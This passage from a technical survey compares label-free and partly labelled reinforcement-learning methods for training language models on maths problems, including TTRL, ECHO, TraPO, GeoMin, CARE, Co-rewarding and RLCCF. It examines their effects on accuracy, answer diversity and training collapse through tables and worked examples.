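3. After a majority vote, ECHO uses narrower clipping limits for responses that end confidently and wider ones for responses that don't.
4. It multiplies each token's advantage by 1 + aS, where S is higher for uncertain tokens and a sets the strength.

The last step enlarges updates where the model is uncertain, which is nearly the opposite of what Adv-Res does. But both methods only rescale an advantage that the vote has already set, so a correct rollout in the minority still gets a negative advantage. When all rollouts agree, the advantages are zero and rescaling has no effect, whereas an additive entropy bonus would still push entropy up.

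The narrower clipping limits could also reduce diversity. Park and colleagues' results suggest that tightening the upper limit lowers entropy more than tightening the lower limit raises it.

The branching rule could do more to help a correct minority. If a single token decided the answer to Problem B, four branches could produce one rollout with the popular wrong answer and one with each of three rarer answers. The vote would then no longer reflect how likely the model is to give each answer, which could let a correct minority win but could also make a correct majority lose.

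Anyone reimplementing ECHO would need the code, because the published settings are inconsistent with the definition of confidence. Confidence is defined as a mean of k probabilities, which cannot exceed 1/k, yet the reference level for branching is 1.2. One experiment also used a pruning threshold of 1.2, which should have removed every branch but didn't.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues report their text results mainly as pass@16. The table gives averages over five tests.

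| Model and training set | Untrained | TTRL | ETTRL branching | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 47.1 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 47.1 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 70.9 | 75.6 |

ECHO has the highest average in every row and is well above the untrained model, but several of the paper's numbers conflict. After training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, pass@16 on AIME 2025 is 33.3% in the main results and 54.3% in the test of individual components. Qwen3-8B starts at 50.0% on AIME 2024 in the main results and at 39.4% in a comparison with labelled GRPO, although ECHO's final score is 53.3% in both. In another comparison, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, three of the baselines' pass@16 figures match the pass@1 figures in *ETTRL*. If they are pass@1, much of ECHO's lead there comes from comparing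 different measures.

There is less evidence on pass@1. Training with ECHO on the GeoQA geometry set raised average pass@1 on image-based maths from 40.3% to 42.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 56.2% to 60.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B. For text problems, the tables give pass@1 only in tests of the pruning settings, with no untrained model for comparison. With the default settings, pass@1 was 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 22.9% on AMC, where pass@16 was 75.9%. It is therefore unclear how much of the usual gain in pass@1 ECHO keeps on text problems.

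Those tests do show that pruning can remove correct answers. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 1.2 reduced pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 16.7% and pass@1 to zero. Zhao, Yang and colleagues explain that a hard problem may need a long derivation during which the model is unsure, and pruning can stop the derivation before it reaches the answer. In an independent test by Zhou and colleagues, ECHO's pass@16 was above TTRL's on all three benchmarks but below the base model's on two.

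### Entropy bands and selected tokens

A fixed bonus is usually too weak or too strong, so some methods adjust it during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that changes λ to keep entropy above a threshold, such as the model's entropy before training.

Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, instead skips updates to the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In training with labels, Clip-Cov and the related KL-Cov beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter one, according to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the training library verl. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that entropy fell slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64, while an agent was trained with Clip-Cov.

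This stability may not last. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown to the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format.

There are fewer examples from label-free training. Besides the KL-Cov runs by Joarder and colleagues, there is SPINE (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which comes closest to combining the two ideas. *Timbre* (2026) describes SPINE as updating only selected tokens and keeping entropy within a band to prevent collapse. A band on average token entropy would not be enough to protect pass@k, because varied wording can keep the average up while every response gives the same answer. Selecting tokens could help if the selected tokens are those where different answers diverge.

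## Adding a small set of labelled problems: TraPO and its successors

The remedies so far change how strongly the majority vote affects the model, but the vote still determines which answers are rewarded, and on Problem B the majority answer is usually wrong. A true label would correct that. Labels are expensive mainly in bulk, so the question is how much a few hundred or a few thousand labels can help when the other training problems have none.

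### The mixed reward

*TraPO*, which appeared in December 2025, starts by combining the two rewards. For a rollout y on a given problem,

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ if } y \text{ gives the true answer, else } 0 & \text{(labelled problem)} \\ 1 \text{ if } y \text{ gives the majority answer, else } 0 & \text{(unlabelled problem)} \end{cases}$$

A confidence measure can replace the vote. With either one, unlabelled problems get the same reward as in label-free training, so the labels can help on those problems only through the shared weights.

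That help turns out to be small. The table gives average pass@1 on six maths tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as *TraPO* reports it.

| Training problems | Method | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 19.0 |
| 45K unlabelled | Best of four label-free rewards | 38.3 |
| 1K labelled | True labels only | 39.4 |
| 1K labelled, 3K unlabelled | Simple mixing, four rewards | 39.2 to 40.0 |
| 1K labelled, 3K unlabelled | TraPO | 42.6 |
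| 4K labelled | True labels only | 43.1 |
| 4K labelled, 12K unlabelled | TraPO | 45.6 |
| 45K labelled | True labels only | 45.5 |

A thousand labels do slightly better than 45,000 unlabelled problems, and mixing in 3,000 unlabelled problems adds at most 0.6 points to that.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (May 2026) gives stronger evidence against simple mixing. It labelled a random 20% of the problems during training and used the majority vote for the rest. On Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy was 35.5%, compared with 36.5% for TTRL with no labels, and training still collapsed. Training on the labelled problems alone gave better results. In a separate test, training became stable when the study masked out the problems whose majority answer was wrong. Wrong votes can therefore still do harm when other problems are labelled, so a useful method has to find them.

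### Comparing histories of agreement

TraPO tries to find them by following each problem over time. After every pass through the data, it records a pass rate. For a labelled problem this is the share of rollouts with the true answer, and for an unlabelled one it is the share with the current majority answer. The sequence of pass rates is the problem's history. If $P^{(t)}$ is an unlabelled problem's pass rate after pass t, and $\bar P^{(t)}$ is the average for the trusted problems, TraPO computes the cosine similarity

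$$S = \frac{\sum_t P^{(t)}\,\bar P^{(t)}}{\sqrt{\sum_t (P^{(t)})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\bar P^{(t)})^2}}$$

An unlabelled problem enters training if its similarity is in the top 10% or exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. Its history then joins the trusted histories that make up the average.

Before this selection, TraPO runs a warm-up of several passes in which only the labelled problems update the model. The warm-up matters because agreement on a problem tends to rise once the model trains on its own majority answer. If agreement rises during the warm-up, the cause must be something the model learned from the labelled problems. This is some evidence that the majority answer is right, though a model can also become more confident in a mistake.

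Suppose the trusted average over three passes is (0.3, 0.5, 0.7).

| History | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 1, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.49 |

The second row could be Problem B, where the popular wrong answer is becoming more common. The third row never changes, and because cosine similarity ignores scale, a constant 0.2 would also score 0.95. A history that runs backwards still scores 0.81.

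With eight rollouts, as in TraPO's experiments, the majority answer has a share of at least 1/8, so the last row shows the lowest possible similarity to this average. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore admit every problem and 0.5 nearly every one, so training after the warm-up would amount to simple mixing. But the reported results depend on the threshold, with average accuracy rising from 39.4% at 0.1 to 42.6% at 0.5, so the code probably applies a narrower rule than the published formula.

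Whatever the exact rule, the ranking is informative. In *TraPO*'s tests, accuracy was over 40 points higher on the 10% of unlabelled problems with the most similar histories than on the 10% with the least similar. When each method chose 30% of the unlabelled problems, TraPO's choice led to an average of 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for self-certainty and 39.7% for a random choice. The average fell to 40.1% with half of the problems and 39.2% with all of them.

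The paper also proves a bound on the model's error, but the proof assumes much of what is in doubt. It assumes that correct responses to similar problems push the weights in compatible directions, and that correct and incorrect responses do not affect one another. One term of the bound also shrinks as agreement among rollouts rises, even when the answer they agree on is wrong.

### How strong the results are

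TraPO's clearest success is its 2.6-point lead over simple mixing. Three runs with the data in different orders averaged 42.8%, with a spread of 0.4 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. Even with 500 labelled and 3,500 unlabelled problems, TraPO scored 41.7%, higher than the score from training on 1,000 labelled problems alone.

The comparison with training on 45,000 labels is weaker. According to the abstract, the method wins on all benchmarks, but it scores lower on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%), and ties on Minerva. Its overall lead on maths is 0.1 points, and the score for the model trained on 45,000 labels comes from an earlier paper.

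The larger run also spent roughly a fifth as long on each problem. Labelled training on eight GPUs took about 25 hours for 4,000 problems and about 57 hours for 45,000. *TraPO* links its result to earlier findings that more passes over a small, well-chosen set can beat fewer passes over a large one. The 45,000-label score may therefore understate what full labels can achieve.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, label-free training collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving, much like the fully labelled run. The final scores don't reflect the collapse because they come from the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, before it happened. On maths, TTRL averaged 19.5% and TraPO 20.7%, compared with 17.1% for the untrained model. On three general reasoning tests, training with TTRL, TraPO or full labels lowered the model's average. TraPO recommends using the method where labelled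 training already works well for the model, since otherwise the labelled histories are a poor guide.

### GeoMin: looking inside the model

*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as TraPO, argues that TraPO is too selective. In the paper's data, the majority answer was correct for 81.8% of the problems TraPO selected, but TraPO selected only 12.3% of all the unlabelled problems with a correct majority answer. The histories of individual problems fluctuate even when the majority answer is correct, while their average rises smoothly.

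GeoMin instead compares hidden states, the vectors that the model computes internally. It takes the vector for each rollout's last token in every layer and scales it to length 1, so that only its direction matters. In the first stage, the model trains only on labelled problems for 100 steps. GeoMin fits one von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, to the directions of the correct rollouts and another to those of the incorrect ones. Where the two kinds of rollout overlap on a problem, it triples the advantages to help the model separate them.

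The second stage adds unlabelled problems. Let $d_i$ measure how much closer rollout i is to the correct distribution than to the incorrect one, summed over the 10% of layers that separate the two best. With G rollouts, the problem's score is

$$s = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sigma_i\,d_i, \qquad \sigma_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{in the majority} \\ -1 & \text{in the minority} \end{cases}$$

GeoMin then splits the scores into a high group and a low group, and trains only on problems whose scores probably belong to the high group.

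Suppose the hidden states reveal correctness perfectly, with d = +1 for correct rollouts and −1 for incorrect ones. Problem A scores +1 because its majority rollouts look right and its minority rollouts look wrong. Problem B scores −0.2, so GeoMin would probably leave it out. The score is less reliable when answers are scattered. For example, if two of ten rollouts share a wrong answer, one is correct and seven make other mistakes, the score is +0.4 even though the majority answer is wrong, because each of the seven wrong minority rollouts raises the score.

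On Qwen3-8B-Base with labels for 10% of the problems, GeoMin averaged 47.9% on maths, compared with 43.8% for TraPO, 43.2% for simple mixing and 46.7% for training with all the labels. Of the problems GeoMin selected, 89.5% had a correct majority answer, and it found 88.5% of all such problems. With labels for only 1% of the problems, it reached 44.2% on maths.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the unlabelled problems. Removing the second stage lowered the average by only 1.7 points, to about 46.2%, which is still well above TraPO and close to the full-label baseline. So most of GeoMin's lead over TraPO may come from how it trains on labelled problems. The main comparison has no plain GRPO run on the labelled tenth alone, and the full-label baseline doesn't use the tripled advantages, so it is hard to tell how much the labelled tenth and the tripled advantages each contribute.

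### Choosing which problems to label

TraPO and GeoMin take the labelled set as given. *When Self-Belief Misleads* asks instead which problems to label during training, and calls this setting reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR). It values a label by how much it would change the GRPO update. If A is the list of advantages under the true answer and Â the list under the vote, the corrective advantage gap is the distance between them:

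$$\text{CAG} = \lVert A - \hat A \rVert_2$$

A right majority gives a gap of zero. For a wrong majority with share q, facing a correct minority with share c among G rollouts, the GRPO formula gives

$$\text{CAG} = \sqrt{2G\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{q\,c}{(1-q)(1-c)}}\right)}$$

On Problem B, where one of the ten rollouts is correct, the gap is 5.16. If none were correct, the true advantages would all be zero and the gap would be 3.16. If four were correct, it would be 6.03. The gap is therefore larger on problems where the vote would suppress a correct minority, especially a large one.

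The gap depends on the true answer, so it can't be calculated before the problem is labelled. CARE estimates it with two small classifiers based on the final hidden states, response lengths and the distribution of answers. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the problems with the most reliable pseudo-labels, and scales down their advantages when the classifier is less confident. The second predicts how many of the other rollouts are correct, and CARE uses this to estimate the gap. It then requests labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest.

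The table gives average pass@1 on six maths tests with a labelling budget of 20%. "True gap" means choosing which problems to label by the actual gap and using the vote for the rest.

| Model | Base | TTRL | Random labels | True gap | CARE | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
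| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

CARE does better than choosing which problems to label by the true gap, even though CARE can only estimate that gap, most likely because it also drops doubtful problems. Choosing by the true gap still leaves many wrong votes among the 80% of problems without labels, and on the smallest model it gave no gain over TTRL. The 20% labelling budget applies to each training step, so two passes through the data could use labels for up to 40% of the distinct problems.

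### DE-Venus: one framework for several methods

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) puts TraPO, GeoMin, TTRL and four other methods into one framework built on the training library verl. The methods share data formats, sampling and GRPO code, so comparisons should be fairer than between separate codebases. The framework can choose problems before training, build pseudo-labels during it, and filter or correct them afterwards. If no answers are available, it ranks the problems by the model's uncertainty and selects a small sample from across the ranking for labelling. It then uses those labels to choose which problems to label, which to train on with answers chosen by vote, and which to exclude.

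In standard tests, one configuration beat full supervision using 10% of the labels, and another did so using 57.9% of the training data and 29.3% of the annotations. On a business task with a fixed budget of 500 labels, choosing reliable pseudo-labels improved the main metric by up to 14 points. In training for safe behaviour, the framework kept the core safety scores using 13% to 30.7% of the relevant data.

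DE-Venus can save the pseudo-labels that TraPO accepts and reuse them in the next round, which could be a risk for diversity. A saved wrong answer would stay the target even if the correct answer later went from minority to majority, unless the framework's correction step caught the error.

### What labels do for diversity

*TraPO* and *GeoMin* report only single-attempt accuracy, even in their appendices. The main results for CARE also include only single-attempt accuracy. Any benefit for pass@k is therefore an inference from how the methods work.

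The worked example suggests that the benefit could be large. In every row of the table except the first, training sharpens Problem A to its correct majority answer, and only the treatment of Problem B changes.

| Treatment of Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No training on either problem | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Majority vote | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left out of training | 0.55 | 0.91 |
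| True label | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even without a label, filtering out Problem B gives a slightly higher pass@1 than voting on it and preserves all of the original pass@16. Labelling it does better still. These figures again treat the problems as separate.

The example also shows why a method that is better for pass@1 may not be better for pass@k. For every 100 unlabelled problems whose majority answer is correct, TraPO's precision and recall imply that it selects about 12, along with three problems whose majority answer is wrong. GeoMin selects nearly 90, along with about ten whose majority answer is wrong. GeoMin is more precise, but it trains on almost four times as many wrong majority answers, and training on each one can remove the correct minority answers to that problem. TraPO's low recall may therefore protect pass@k, although it wastes data.

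A direct test would compare pass@k at k = 16 and k = 256 for the base model and for models trained on the labelled problems alone, with simple mixing, and with each selection method. The labels-only run is essential because pass@k can fall even when the labels are correct.

### The dispute over full labels

Yue and colleagues found that base models can overtake their RLVR-trained versions at large k, which set off a dispute about what models learn from reinforcement learning. They take this result as evidence that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more likely and does not extend the model's reasoning beyond what the base model can already do. If they are right, this limit applies even when every training problem has a labelled answer.

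Chen and colleagues accept that pass@k falls at large k but reject the conclusion drawn from this. They argue that training on problems whose pass@256 is already close to 1 concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and can make it even less likely to solve other problems that it rarely solves. Average pass@256 could then fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

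They point to the problems that the base model failed 256 times and that became solvable during their run. Such counts need a control in which the base model gets a second set of attempts. If the base model has a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and a second set of 256 would solve the problem about 40% of the time without any training.

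Chen and colleagues have better evidence in the pass@256 gain they got from training only on problems with no correct rollout. Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from such problems, but they define the reward as +1 or −1, so without group normalization the update can lower the probability of the wrong answers and raise that of other answers. They also cite earlier work in which penalizing wrong answers more heavily improved pass@k over a broad range of k.

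They turned this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which estimates how much each problem could still add to large-k pass@k and focuses training on the problems that could add the most. On two hard benchmarks, it raised average pass@k above the base model's at every k they tested, while standard RLVR methods fell below the base model at large k.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, whose title is a reply to Yue and colleagues, also focuses on hard problems that no rollout solves. In the EVOL-RL experiments, adding novelty rewards to labelled training raised pass@16. The decline therefore seems to depend on how the training uses its labels, though these results don't show how much of the improvement is new reasoning and how much is easier access to solutions that were already possible.

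The number of passes is a particular concern for methods with few labels, because pass@256 fell late in the run by Chen and colleagues. TraPO's settings include a warm-up of eight or ten passes over the labelled problems before it uses any others. Training on a small labelled set could therefore keep pass@1 high while the model loses rare solutions, and single-attempt scores would not reveal this loss.

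The argument also affects which problems to label. CARE favours problems where the majority answer is wrong but a sizeable minority of answers are correct. Pass@256 on those is usually near its ceiling already, so a label mostly improves pass@1, and leaving the problem out would protect pass@256 without one. Labels could raise pass@256 most on problems that no rollout solves. But the corrective advantage gap ranks these lowest among problems with wrong majorities, and ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from their labels.

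## Rewards from rephrased questions and several models: Co-rewarding and RLCCF

A labelled set corrects wrong majority answers with outside information. Without labels, the nearest substitute is a second vote that uses a reworded question, an older copy of the model or a different model. The second vote can overturn a wrong majority only if its errors differ from those of the first.

### When a second opinion adds information

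Suppose three voters each answer a two-way question correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

If the three always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models the cases in between by giving each problem a random difficulty that the voters share. In that model, a correlation of 0.2 between the voters' errors lowers the majority's accuracy to 62.6%, which removes nearly half the benefit of voting. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 60.8%.

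Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent voters are each right 40% of the time and all wrong answers coincide, as they must on a question with only two possible answers, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. If no two wrong answers match and ties are broken at random, the vote is right 49.6% of the time. Maths problems with numerical answers are closer to the second case, so they suit voting better than multiple-choice questions do.

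Liu's measurements fit this. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 12 solutions from one large Qwen model got 11 of the 30 problems right. A panel of four models from different developers got 17 right, which was every problem with a correct solution among the 12. On the multiple-choice GPQA, the panel's lead was only 2.6 points and not statistically significant. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, all the panel members gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions, an error that voting can't detect.

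Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so models with independent errors may become harder to find as accuracy improves.

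### Swapping labels between a question and its paraphrase

The second set of votes that takes the least compute comes from the same model answering a rephrased question. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use Qwen3-32B to rewrite each training problem with new wording and a new setting but the same answer. The model in training then answers each version eight times. The majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other, and GRPO trains the model on both. This method was first called Co-Reward and is now called Co-rewarding-I.

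On Problem B, the swap helps if the wording causes the wrong answer. If the correct answer is the most common one on the rewritten version, training reinforces the one correct rollout on the original instead of penalizing it. But the rewritten version receives the original's wrong label, so training penalizes its correct rollouts. If the model lacks the necessary mathematics, the most common answers to both versions are likely to be wrong, and the swap changes little.

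Self-Harmony instead combines the two votes by picking the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its frequencies on the original question and its variants, according to *Learning What to Practice* (2026). An answer with frequencies of 50% and 10% scores 17%, while an answer with 20% on both scores 20%. With an ordinary average, the first answer would win, 30% to 20%.

Part of Co-rewarding-I's gain comes from the extra training questions. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, average accuracy on four maths tests was 58.6% with plain voting on the original questions, 59.8% with training on the original and rephrased questions without swapping labels, and 60.3% with Co-rewarding-I. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were 38.8%, 40.0% and 40.9%.

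The swap kept training stable on MATH, but Co-rewarding-I still collapsed on DAPO-14k, a larger set of about 14,000 problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed the DAPO problems less. Another possible explanation is a shared bias towards one answer, as in Ding's theory. If a model answers 0 to every question and every paraphrase, swapping the labels changes nothing.

In their case study, a model trained with plain voting gives such an answer. It correctly works out that a sum is 142, then gives 0 as its final answer. After collapse, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell from 73.4% to 2.8% on MATH-500, but only from 51.1% to 50.2% on MMLU-Pro. The model had mostly kept its ability to reason, but its boxed answers no longer followed from its reasoning.

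### A slowly updated teacher

Co-rewarding-II takes the pseudo-labels from a second copy of the model, the teacher. The teacher starts out identical to the model in training (the student), and at each step its weights move slightly towards the student's:

$$w_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,w_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{student}}$$

α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher moves about 1% of the way toward the student per step at first and only about 0.01% by the end. The starting model still makes up about 22% of the teacher's weights after 300 steps. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its majority answer decides which of the student's eight rollouts earn a reward.

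The delay interrupts the feedback that drives collapse. If the student begins to answer 0 to everything, the teacher's labels don't change right away, so the student loses reward and the update pushes it back toward those labels. The delay helps much less on Problem B, where the teacher starts with the same wrong majority answer as the student. That majority changes only if training on other problems improves the teacher's answers.

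The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024. Co-rewarding-III combines the teacher with swapped labels.

| Model and training set | Base | Plain voting | I | II | III | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 31.2 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 30.8 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 29.8 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 39.7 |
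| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 31.2 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO-14k | 30.8 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 29.8 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

The teacher matters most on DAPO-14k, where training with it scores 3.4 to 11.2 points higher than plain voting. This comparison favors plain voting, because at least one of its scores, the 46.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base, comes from before its collapse. The large gains over the base models are less informative. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on MATH-500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, a much easier test, so much of its GSM8K gain probably came from learning the expected answer format.

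Updating the teacher during training also matters. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 61.3% with a moving teacher and 58.5% with a frozen one. Pseudo-label accuracy rose steadily with the moving teacher but stayed nearly flat with the frozen one.

Zhang and colleagues also report pass@k from test-time training on AMC, which has 83 questions. Each cell in the next table gives average accuracy and pass@64.

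| Model | Before training | Plain voting | Co-rewarding-I | Co-rewarding-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 / 75.9 | 44.4 / 85.5 | 45.8 / 73.5 | 41.6 / 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.0 / 86.8 | 51.4 / 85.5 | 53.6 / 84.3 | 49.3 / 91.6 |

Swapping labels with a paraphrase gave the highest accuracy and the lowest pass@64 on both models. At pass@64, it solved two fewer questions than each untrained model, a gap small enough to be noise. Training with the teacher gave the lowest accuracy of the three trained models and the highest pass@64, ten questions above the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and four above the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base. This is the most direct evidence that a second source of votes can preserve diversity, but a shorter run of plain voting might give a similar trade-off. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy would show whether the teacher does better than early stopping.

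The untrained models' pass@64 may also be too low. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, measured untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 32.9% on AMC, almost twice the 17.3% here. If the difference comes from correct answers being marked wrong for their format, some of the apparent gain in pass@64 also comes from better formatting.

### RLCCF: four models and a weighted vote

Yuan and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Coevolutionary Collective Feedback (RLCCF), pools votes from models made by different developers. Each of N models answers a question K times. The pseudo-label is

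$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{n=1}^{N} SC_n\,c_n(a)$$

where $c_n(a)$ is the number of times model n gives answer a, and $SC_n$, its self-consistency, is the share of its rollouts that give its most common answer. Every model then trains with GRPO on its own rollouts, with a reward for agreeing with the group's answer.

The weights favour confident models. A model's most common answer counts in proportion to the square of its share of that model's rollouts, because the share determines both the number of votes and the weight of each vote. Suppose three models each give the correct answer in 5 of 16 rollouts and scatter the rest across different wrong answers, while a fourth gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 16. An unweighted vote picks the correct answer by 15 to 14, but the weighted vote picks the wrong one by 12.3 to 4.7.

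On MATH-500, Yuan and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between self-consistency and accuracy. Weighting the vote raised the four models' average scores slightly, by 0.3 to 1.0 points over an unweighted vote.

They trained the models on 700 MATH problems for three passes, with 16 rollouts per model. The baselines, including TTRL, trained each model separately and used 64 rollouts for the vote, so every method had the same number of votes per question. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. The last row is the accuracy of a majority vote across all four models.

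| Model | Base | TTRL | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| Group vote | 48.7 | 48.1 | 50.9 |

RLCCF beats TTRL by a small margin for Qwen and InternLM, and by about 1.5 points for the other two models. Training the models separately with TTRL improved each one but slightly lowered the accuracy of their joint vote, whereas RLCCF raised that accuracy by 2.2 points. The 4.51% in the abstract is a relative gain. Yuan and colleagues don't report pass@k.

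The argument for RLCCF assumes that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero as the number of models grows. With four models, even independent biases only shrink by half on average. Independence also becomes less plausible during training, because all four models learn from the same labels.

### Whether the voters stay different

*Co-RL* trains separate models on each other's majority answers and analyzes a simplified case with one correct and one wrong answer. Suppose two models give the correct answer with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and learn at the same rate. From the symmetry of the equations, both models end up correct if

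$$p_1 + p_2 > 1$$

and both end up wrong if the sum is below 1. When their majorities differ, each model moves towards the other's answer, and the less confident one crosses 50% first. After that they agree.

If the two models start with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 of answering correctly, both learn the correct answer. If they start with 0.6 and 0.3, both learn the wrong one. Had each trained on its own votes, the first model would have learned the correct answer, and a search across both models would have found it. Pooling many votes from both models with equal weights leads to the same outcomes as swapping votes, so both methods settle a disagreement in favour of the more confident model.

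He and colleagues class Co-Reward and RLCCF among the methods that sharpen existing preferences, which fits this result. However, RLCCF sharpens the preferences of the group of models, so it may push one model towards an answer that model initially gave only rarely.

A model also needs enough diversity to learn from its partner. It must sometimes sample the partner's answer itself, because the reward can't reinforce an answer the model never samples. Two fully sharpened models that give different answers therefore don't change.

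*Co-RL* tracked how often the two models' majority answers agreed during training. Models from the same family quickly reached high agreement, while those from different families kept disagreeing on more problems. Some of that disagreement could be the stuck kind, but the mixed pairs were also more accurate for most of training, which suggests that much of it was useful. *Co-RL* reports average gains on seven text benchmarks of 3.0% to 7.9% over the base models and 0.8% to 2.0% over the strongest label-free baselines.

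RLCCF's results give indirect evidence of how much variety remained. If the four models always gave the same answer, a group vote would be no more accurate than an average member. The vote was 17.9 points more accurate than the average member before training, 14.8 points after RLCCF, and 12.8 points after separate TTRL training. Some variety was lost, but less with RLCCF than with separate training. This gap reflects variety within each model as well as differences between models, so we can't tell from it which of the two shrank. In the one problem that Yuan and colleagues examine in detail, RLCCF moved the models towards the same, correct answer.

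*Consistency-Driven Co-Evolution for Self-Supervised Cross-Representation Learning* (2026) warns that two models rewarded for matching each other may also settle on consistent but incorrect outputs. To prevent this, it gives one model's individual reward a weight of 0.7 and reduces the weights on agreement with the other model to as little as 0.05. This requires a reward that doesn't depend on agreement, such as whether generated code runs. Maths problems without answers usually have no such check.

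Freezing the voters would stop them from converging. Yuan and colleagues' four untrained models reach 81.2% on MATH-500 by voting together, so their joint vote could supply fixed labels for training all four. The frozen-teacher result in *Co-rewarding* suggests that this would lower accuracy somewhat, because the labels could not improve during training. Training on fixed labels would also still sharpen each model towards one answer per problem. Measuring pass@k for each model and for the group, with fixed and evolving voters, would show how much of the loss of diversity comes from convergence between models and how much from sharpening within each one.

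## Softer and more selective voting: EMPO, CuMa and OM-GRPO

Paraphrases and peer models add a second source of votes. Another option, which uses less compute, is to keep one model and one set of rollouts and change how the votes turn into rewards. Training can reward every answer in proportion to its frequency, skip problems where no answer stands out, or weight votes by how likely they are to be right.

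### Sixteen rollouts under two kinds of vote

Suppose eight of 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, four give the correct answer, and the other four each give a unique answer. A hard vote gives the first eight a reward of 1 and the rest 0. With a frequency reward, each rollout's reward is the share of the group that gave the same answer, so the mean reward is 0.328 and the standard deviation is 0.184.

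| Rollouts | Frequency reward | Advantage, frequency reward | Advantage, hard vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority (8) | 0.5 | +0.93 | +1 |
| Correct answer (4) | 0.25 | −0.42 | −1 |
| Other answers (4) | 0.0625 | −1.44 | −1 |

The correct rollouts are still penalized, but less than half as much. Answers that appear only once do worse than under the hard vote. If one of them had been correct, softening the vote would have hurt it, and pass@k at large k depends heavily on such rare answers.

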